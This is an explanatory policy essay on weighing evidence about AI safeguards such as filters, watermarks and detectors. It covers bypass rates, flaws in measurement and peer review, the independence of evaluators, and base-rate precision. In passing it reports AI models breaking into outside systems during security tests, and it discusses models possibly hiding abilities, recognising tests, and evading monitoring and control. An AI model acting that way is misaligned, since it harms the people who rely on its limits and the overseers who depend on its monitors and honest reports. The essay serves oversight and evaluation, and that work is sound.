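# How Policymakers Should Weigh Unequal Technical Evidence About AI Safeguards

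## What it means to claim that an AI safeguard works

An AI safeguard is a technical measure for preventing or catching harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. Companies add safeguards to chatbots, image generators and software agents so that these systems do not help someone write malware or grow a pathogen, and so that people can tell later what a machine produced. Some laws now depend on safeguards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That rule will do little good if the marks are easy to remove or hard to read reliably. Regulators and standards bodies therefore have to decide which claims about safeguards to believe, and those claims come from academics, government testers and the companies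 selling the product, among others.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training happens while a company is developing the model. People rate the model's answers, and the company trains the model on those ratings. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them.

Filters are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check what a user sends (an input filter) or what the model writes (an output filter) and block what they flag. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the filters on the company's Claude Fable 5 model block a request, the request goes to a weaker model instead.

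Detectors of AI-made content use statistical patterns, such as phrases that language models overuse, to classify text, images or sound as machine-made or human-made. Developers can build these detectors without help from the companies whose models produced the content.

A language model writes by choosing each next word from a list of candidates. Where several would do equally well ("overcast" or "grey"), it normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the sequence of choices fits it. Anthropic says a match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, perhaps just as a heavy editor. The absence of a match does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key. The method is also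 weak on short passages and on computer code, where few words are interchangeable, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

Monitoring of use starts after release. Companies keep logs, search them for patterns of misuse and step in when they find some.

Most developers use several safeguards at once. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. A safeguard with obvious holes may therefore still be worth having, because others may cover them. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how much protection the combined safeguards give in real use, partly because models change too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data.

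### The basic measures

Suppose testers send a filter 1,000 requests for malware and 1,000 ordinary programming questions, and it flags 950 of the malware requests and 20 of the programming questions. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful requests it flags, is 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 2%. How likely a flagged request is to be harmful also depends on how common harmful requests are. The same two measures apply to a detector of AI-written text, with AI-written text in place of harmful requests and human-written text in place of harmless ones.

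Either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A filter that blocks everything has perfect sensitivity. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and accepted that this would annoy users.

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Bypasses vary widely in what they give an attacker. In Anthropic's terms, a minor bypass unlocks only things the filter blocked as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

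The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get past a safeguard that succeed in a given test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) warns against inferring it from a filter's block rate, because a request that gets past the filter succeeds only if the model behind it then produces something harmful.

### Six parts of a testable claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true/false statement about a property of a particular object. "The safeguard works" does not meet this definition, because nobody could say what observation would make it false. It becomes a claim once the person making it states which version of the safeguard works, against what harm, against whom, in what setting, by what measure and to what level.

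The version matters because companies change safeguards without changing the product's name. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic retrained the filter in August, and the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A June test of "Fable 5's biology filter" is therefore a test of a different filter from the one in use in September. The problem is worse for a hospital or ministry that builds on someone else's model, because the supplier may update it without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

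"Harmful" also needs a definition. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's filters should always block the worst requests, such as those for ransomware, and should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits. They block a large fraction of low-risk requests and are supposed to let benign ones through. Fraud and scams without malware fall outside these filters, so a fraud regulator could learn nothing from the filters' success rate.

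Test sets raise the same difficulty, because they can include prompts that a model could answer without failing at anything a regulator cares about. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a large study of bypasses and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed.

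Whether a safeguard works also depends on the attacker. One safeguard tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* was an instruction that primes the model to refuse. With it in place, 3% of harmful requests succeeded when made plainly, 13% when an attack appended a suffix to them, and 75% when an adversary searched for fluent wordings. A vendor could truthfully report only the 3% figure. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them.

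The setting is where people use the safeguard and what else is around it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected partners. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends reporting on each major configuration separately because configurations can differ in this way.

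The measure is probably the easiest of the six to get wrong without noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one bypass method had an attack success rate of 89% and a rival had 31% on the same model. The 89% came from drawing 392 responses for each harmful goal and counting the goal as reached if the most promising response was harmful. The 31% came from drawing one response per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% for *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They also sent plain requests, with no bypass method, to an older open model 50 times each with its randomness turned up, and reached 83% of the goals.

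Someone also has to judge whether each response counts as a successful attack, and the grader is often another AI model. If *a* is the true attack success rate, *s* is the grader's sensitivity and *f* is its false-positive rate, the measured rate will be, on average, *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*). Two systems that both truly fail half the time can therefore get different measured rates. If the grader has *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the first system's responses, the measured rate is 60%. If it has *s* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second's, the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both.

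Graders can also refuse to score a response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and counting those responses as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard.

Two other recent papers propose much the same remedy. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that testers state what counts as success and whether they are counting responses or goals, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of permitted attempts in advance.

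Finally, the claim should specify how well the safeguard must perform to count as working. This level need not be a percentage. In the example that accompanies the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testers estimate how much effort a malicious person would need to evade the safeguards, and a risk model uses that estimate to calculate roughly how much misuse the safeguards would deter. The developer can then compare the result with a limit set beforehand. Without some kind of limit, a regulator can't use a test result to decide whether the safeguard is good enough.

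### Rewriting "blocks 99% of harmful requests"

Take a sentence of the sort that might appear on a product page: "Our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests." Naming the version and the product settles which filter and where. "Harmful requests" can become "requests for working malware". The attackers might be security professionals who know about the filter and may try each goal 50 times. The measure can be the number of goals reached, with outside experts judging the output. The level then needs two numbers, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, since otherwise a filter that blocks everything would pass. The result is longer and much less catchy:

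> Version 2.3 of the filter, as used in the public chat product, let security professionals reach no more than 5 of 500 malware-writing goals. The professionals knew about the filter and had 50 tries at each goal. Two outside experts judged whether the output was working malicious code. The same version blocked no more than 2% of ordinary programming requests.

The slogan could be true even if this claim is false. If a filter lets a given request through one time in a hundred, and the tries are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting it through at least once. The choice of the 500 goals also matters, and they should be new to the filter's makers. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that one filter was right on 91.0% of prompts from public test sets but on 33.8% of new ones.

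After Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter and announced that it blocks "the specific technique" in that report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic identified both the filter and the attack, so someone with access to them could check the claim. However, the announcement does not give the number of trials or the success rate of variations on the technique. Quoting only the 99% would make a claim about one technique sound like a claim about attacks in general.

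### What a regulator receives

No single document is likely to supply all six parts. GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and the guidance that governments have produced so far mostly concerns other kinds of test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, but explicitly leaves safeguard testing out of its scope. What arrives is therefore a mixture:

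- A peer-reviewed paper describes a method, data, results and limitations, and other researchers have read it before publication. Review takes months, so the models in it may be old.
- A preprint has the same form, but its authors post it before review or without any. Technical reports from research centres are similar; GovAI's carries a note that it had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.
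- A system card, or model report, is the document a company publishes with a new model, covering tests of its abilities and a description of its safeguards. Contents vary. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for tests of dangerous capabilities, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each report had useful details that the other two lacked.
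- A marketing page usually has a headline figure and a list of uses or customers, often with no account of the test behind the figure.
- A bug-bounty result is a report from an outsider whom the company has invited to look for bypasses, typically for a reward. It sets out the steps that worked. It seldom shows how many other people tried and got nowhere.
- A government test may come with early access to the model and its safeguards, and much of it may stay secret. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the UK's institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish selected results, and not intend its tests as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". Sometimes the public hears of a result only through the company. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agree that they are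 "extraordinarily strong", without giving figures.
- An audit is an outside body's check of a company's documents and controls against a standard. In the scheme that Lee and colleagues propose, the checker asks whether the file is complete and consistent, whether the evidence is authentic and whether the controls still work.
- An incident record covers what went wrong in actual use, with the system involved, the harm and the response. It contains only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down.

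### Two ways to be wrong

A policymaker can trust a safeguard that fails, or reject or forbid one that helps. The first error leaves people relying on protection they do not have. For example, a government might allow a dangerous model onto the market, or a school might punish a student because a detector mistook the student's own work for a machine's. The second error can allow misuse that the safeguard would have stopped, or deprive the public of a product that the safeguard had made safe enough to release.

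Demanding more proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Developers face a similar choice with every request. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions at Fable 5's launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, but this also blocked people asking about their symptoms or lab results. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

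*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports an experiment whose results could lead a regulator into either error. With no safeguard, the fluent attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A separate guard model, a kind of filter, cut that to 3%. Five of the six other safeguards left the rate between 69% and 79%, which is within the margin of error around the undefended rate, so they made no detectable difference against this attacker. A regulator who approved all seven because layers are good would have trusted five with no measurable effect, while one who concluded from those five that safeguards of this sort are useless would also have rejected the guard model.

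## What authorship and place of publication say about reliability

Policymakers often sort technical evidence by where it appeared. Peer-reviewed papers go at the top, preprints below them and company reports at the bottom. The ranking is quick and takes no technical skill, and it would be sensible if four things were true:

1. Reviewers can tell sound work from unsound, so their approval makes a paper more trustworthy.
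2. Someone reading a paper can see the errors that matter most.
3. Journals and conferences publish a fair sample of the studies that people carry out.
4. People with a product to sell report on it less reliably than outsiders do.

All four contain some truth. None of them holds well enough to support the ranking.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its reviewers are by sending the same papers to two committees that worked separately. The 2014 test used 166 papers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. A paper accepted by one committee had only about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other.

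The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. If they had accepted papers at the same rates by drawing lots, they would have disagreed about roughly 39% of them, and a paper accepted by one would have had a 26% chance with the other. So the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. The same study followed the submissions for seven years and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. It concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

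NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of its submissions, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them. The figure falls to 16.0% if borderline acceptances and borderline rejections count as agreement, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees agreed much less about which papers deserved the conference's most prestigious slots. One picked 29 of the shared papers and the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. A regulator therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim that its method earned a spotlight at a leading conference.

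Both experiments measure how consistently committees accept papers, not whether the papers are correct. Conference reviewers also judge whether a result is new and interesting, so two of them can agree that a paper is right and still disagree about accepting it. The results therefore don't show how many accepted papers are wrong. They do show that whether a paper appears at a conference or only as a preprint depends partly on luck, since many preprints are papers that happened to be reviewed by a less sympathetic committee.

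### Errors that a reviewer cannot see

Reviewers read a manuscript but seldom rerun the experiments, so they can easily miss a mistake in the code or data. A common mistake in machine learning is data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training and the score overstates how well the system will do on new material. Suppose a developer trains a detector of AI-written essays on a random nine-tenths of its essay collection and tests it on the rest. If the same students wrote essays in both parts, the detector can recognise a student's habits and answer correctly without having learned much about AI writing.

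Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalyzed studies in which complex models had reportedly predicted civil wars far better than an old, simple statistical method, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage. Their total includes only mistakes already caught, so it can't tell us how common leakage is, but it does show that leakage gets past reviewers in many fields.

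Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code, and succeeded with 63.5%. His failures may partly reflect his own skill or patience, and a method he couldn't rebuild may still work. Still, a regulator who needs someone to check a published detector should expect that the paper alone will sometimes not be enough.

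Peer reviewers also let through weaknesses that are visible in the paper itself. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without either, a reader can't tell whether a filter that scored two points higher is better or whether the difference is due to chance.

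In *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that fast publication and weak scientific standards leave policymakers with so much noise that they can't tell which risks deserve priority, and that this helps companies capture their regulators. Drawing on sciences that went through replication crises, they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, run studies large enough to detect the effect they are looking for, and publish negative results. They argue by analogy with those sciences and do not measure how often AI safety findings fail to replicate, but the remedies seem worth having whatever the rate is.

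### The studies that stayed in the drawer

Peer reviewers see only the studies that researchers submit. Medicine has an unusually clean measurement of how unsubmitted studies affect the published record, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, holds the plans and results of the trials that companies register in support of a new drug, whether or not a journal publishes them.

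Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were written up in a way that made them look positive, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, though the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger, on average, in the journals than in the FDA's files.

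Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, readers don't see them. This is why GRADE, a widely used system for grading medical evidence, lets assessors lower the rating of a body of studies when they suspect that some are missing.

The temptation to publish only favorable results is probably greater with AI safeguards than with drugs. A drug trial takes years and many people know about it, whereas a developer can test a filter against twenty sets of prompts in an afternoon and publish the best three results. Regulators seldom have a list of the tests a developer planned, so they have nothing to compare the published tests with.

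### Who paid

The evidence for distrusting company reports is stronger than the evidence for trusting journals. In the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who funded them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

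The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual design checks and slightly better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). So a reviewer with a checklist would not have caught the difference. Sponsors can influence results in ways the checklist misses, such as comparing their drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival drug.

Sponsorship is a reason to give a study less weight, but it doesn't justify ranking studies by venue, because journals often publish sponsored work. AI companies' employees also write conference papers and preprints, so the question of who paid applies to every document.

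### What only the company knows

Policymakers who rank company reports lowest will often discount the only data on the system that people actually use. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). An academic with a test set could not have discovered this, and even a good test of the filter itself would have missed it, because the filter was not running on those conversations.

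Companies can also be wrong about their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. As far as anyone can tell, the first account was honest, but it was incomplete and might have stayed so if no outsider had been due to see the files.

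The company also decides how to summarise its evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a survey about how people used the model, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Reviewing the report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported it, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

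*EvalSafetyGap* sensibly treats a system card as authoritative about which tests the company says it ran, but not as independent evidence that one company's model is safer than another's.

### METR's October 2026 review

Outside review is the obvious remedy, and METR's review of the August report shows how much its value depends on the details. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage from much of the rest. It also lists ways this argument could be wrong. For example, models might hide their abilities better than the company thinks, or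 recognise more often that they are being tested.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A year earlier, METR had seen more for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and let it interview staff. In October 2026 Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking the text.

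METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It did not attribute the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public report would therefore have overrated a safeguard that regulators would be asked to rely on. Outsiders still can't examine the examples and have to take METR's word for what they imply.

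"Independent evaluator agrees that risk is low" would be an accurate but misleading headline for this review, because a regulator might take it as an endorsement of the safeguards, which METR did not give. The agreement will also soon be out of date, because it rests on the limits of models from July 2026, and later models will be more capable.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Companies and their critics argued about outside evaluation throughout the autumn of 2026. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Both its demands and the objections to them mostly concern money, access, the right to publish and the choice of tests.

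The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks this misses indirect ties. He traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if an oil company's investors paid for the body that inspected it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

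In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviews AEF-1, the forum's written standard for independence. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

Bak-Coleman's map shows ties but does not identify a finding that they changed. METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, which counts against the idea that it is captured, but outsiders can't see what an evaluator decided not to pursue. A good test, from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every potential conflict in full. I think many would trust it somewhat less because of the ties Bak-Coleman describes, but still more than the company's own word.

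"Outside testing" can involve very different levels of access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) could query the model remotely and ran it on 38 hard software tasks. Anthropic gave it only a little extra information, and METR says the tasks could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. On 15 October Anthropic announced much greater access for METR. Six METR staff would get company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Level Internal Access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the terms fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised in September.

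Access does not automatically bring the right to publish. The letter would let companies redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without any right to approve the public text, though METR says it did not design this pilot to hold them robustly to account. Under the October announcement, Anthropic likewise had no veto over METR's risk analysis.

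METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It knew more than it had in October, but readers could check less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The extra access sharpened METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

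Evaluators who can't choose their tests may thoroughly examine the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses dangers that arise while the company is still developing it or using it internally, and can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator and also offers a monitoring tool, so it stands to gain if companies agree. The argument is still sound, since the 133 million unfiltered exchanges were this kind of gap in coverage.

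These conditions can also conflict. An evaluator that works inside the company has more to lose if the company doesn't invite it back, and Bak-Coleman doubts that any standard like AEF-1 can remove that pressure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that the companies also pick their evaluators. The pressure would be weaker if a law required the audit and someone other than the company appointed the auditor.

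### Better guides than the venue

Raff recorded dozens of features of the 255 papers whose methods he tried to rebuild. Where a paper was published made no statistically significant difference to whether he succeeded. He succeeded more often when the paper was easy to read and gave the settings used, and much more often when its authors answered his emails. These results concern whether others can rebuild a method, and nobody seems to have done the same study of claims about safeguards. The questions below therefore rest partly on judgement, but each can be asked of a journal article, a preprint or a company report.

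- Can a stranger check the working? *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* gives 0.175 as the chance that a second committee would again reject a rejected paper. It also prints the formula, which comes to 0.82. A reader with a calculator can find and fix the mistake, which would be impossible if the authors had printed only the answer.
- Did the authors fix the test and the measure of success before they saw any results? A dated plan, lodged with someone else, is the best proof. It was the FDA's copies of the plans that let Turner and colleagues see which trials had changed their story on the way into print.
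- Does the document list every test that the authors ran, with the number of trials and the uncertainty in each result? "We selected the following examples" is a warning sign.
- Who could have changed or stopped the document, and what did they remove? METR's October and November reviews both answer this near the top. A report that an outside evaluator wrote under a veto, without mentioning the veto, deserves less trust than a company report that is open about its authorship.
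- Does it contain anything that its authors would have preferred to leave out? Anthropic gained nothing commercially by disclosing the unfiltered exchanges, so that part of its report is easier to believe than the reassuring parts. A company could admit to small faults in order to seem candid about large ones, however, so this should not count for much on its own.
- Could the claim turn out to be false? Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature while they don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. When a claim is too vague to test, its author and venue make no difference.

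## Accuracy figures, error rates and rare events

Even an honestly conducted and well-documented test can mislead a policymaker who looks only at overall accuracy, the share of all items that a detector sorts correctly. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. Accuracy gives a missed attack and a false alarm equal weight, and when attacks are rare, it depends almost entirely on how the detector sorts harmless requests.

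### From error rates to precision

A detector can flag a harmful item (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also flag a harmless item (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). Three ratios of these counts matter for policy:

- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- False-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)
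- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Testers usually report sensitivity and the false-positive rate, because they can measure both on any collection of labelled examples. Someone who has to act on a flag needs to know the precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are harmful.

Call the sensitivity *s*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Out of *N* items, *bN* are harmful, and the detector flags *s* × *b* × *N* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of those. Dividing the right flags by all the flags makes *N* cancel:

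> precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is a flag, which changes the probability that an item is harmful from *b* to the precision.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would seem good to most buyers. The filter catches 95 of the harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 100,000. Only roughly one flag in a thousand is therefore correct.

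| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | about 100,000 | 0.10% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold would reduce it much more, but about ten flags in eleven would still be wrong. For rare events, most flags are right only if the false-positive rate *f* is smaller than the sensitivity *s* times the base rate *b*, which here means fewer than one false flag per 105,000 harmless requests.

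Some detectors raise few false alerts even when what they look for is rare. London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were right, and its false-positive rate was 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply about 3.3 million scanned faces, so the system correctly recognised about one passer-by in 1,600. False alerts were about 200 times rarer than that, which is why nearly all the alerts were right. Nobody counted the wanted people the cameras missed, so the system's sensitivity can't be calculated from these figures.

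Outsiders seldom know the base rate of harmful requests to an AI filter, but they can sometimes learn what share of all traffic the filter flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse that flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. On 10 million requests, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. If only 100 of the requests were harmful, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 flags would be wrong, and precision could not exceed 2%. The new filter would still be much better for users than the earlier one.

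### What a wrong flag costs

Whether a policymaker should accept a precision of one in a thousand depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot merely declines to answer or passes the request to a weaker model, about 100,000 harmless requests out of 10 million get a worse answer or none, and the people who made them can rephrase or look elsewhere. Blocking is then worthwhile if stopping one harmful request prevents more than about 1,050 times the harm done by frustrating one innocent user. That is easy to believe for requests for help with a biological weapon, but much harder for requests for help writing spam.

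If each flag leads to a police referral or a charge of cheating, and each request comes from a different person, the same filter would lead to accusations against about 1,050 innocent people for every guilty one. With the better filter, which has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the figure is still about ten. The accused person may not even have written the text that triggered the flag. Anthropic's filters on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also check files, search results and other material that the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

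Human review before any punishment is the usual answer to false alarms, but it can take a lot of staff time. At five minutes a flag, checking the first filter's output would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four people working full time for a year. Checking the better filter's output would take about 90 hours. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for each real case may also stop looking closely.

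A second automated check is cheaper. If another filter has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the two will both wrongly flag only 1% of 1% of harmless requests, or 0.01%. They will also both flag only about 90 of the 100 harmful ones, since each misses some. Filters trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the reduction in false flags will be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues use two stages mainly to save computing. In one version, a filter that needs little computing checks everything and passes about a tenth of traffic to a more accurate one that needs more.

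### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government faced this problem with lie detectors. The Department of Energy, worried about security at its laboratories, asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether polygraph tests could identify employees who were security risks. The council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a hypothetical workforce of 10,000, including 10 spies, with the test set at two thresholds. The last two rows below follow from its counts.

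| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The test setting with much higher accuracy misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be even more accurate, at 99.9%, but would miss all ten.

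These figures overstate how well the polygraph would work in security screening. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that in 90% of random pairs of one liar and one truthful person, the test would rate the liar as more deceptive. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in the laboratory studies. Most of those studies used mock crimes, where the examiner could ask about a specific event. In security screening, the examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information, and even an honest employee may be unsure of the answer. Real spies would also have good reason to learn how to beat the test.

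The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It said that agencies that used it anyway should treat failed tests "only as triggers for detailed follow-up investigation" and never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and no such test existed for spies. The committee also worried about employees who passed, because confidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures.

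It did accept that polygraph programmes might deter some spies or prompt confessions, because people believe the machine works. A government could reasonably keep a weak detector for that purpose, but it would need evidence about deterrence. Belief in the machine might also fade if the error rates became widely known.

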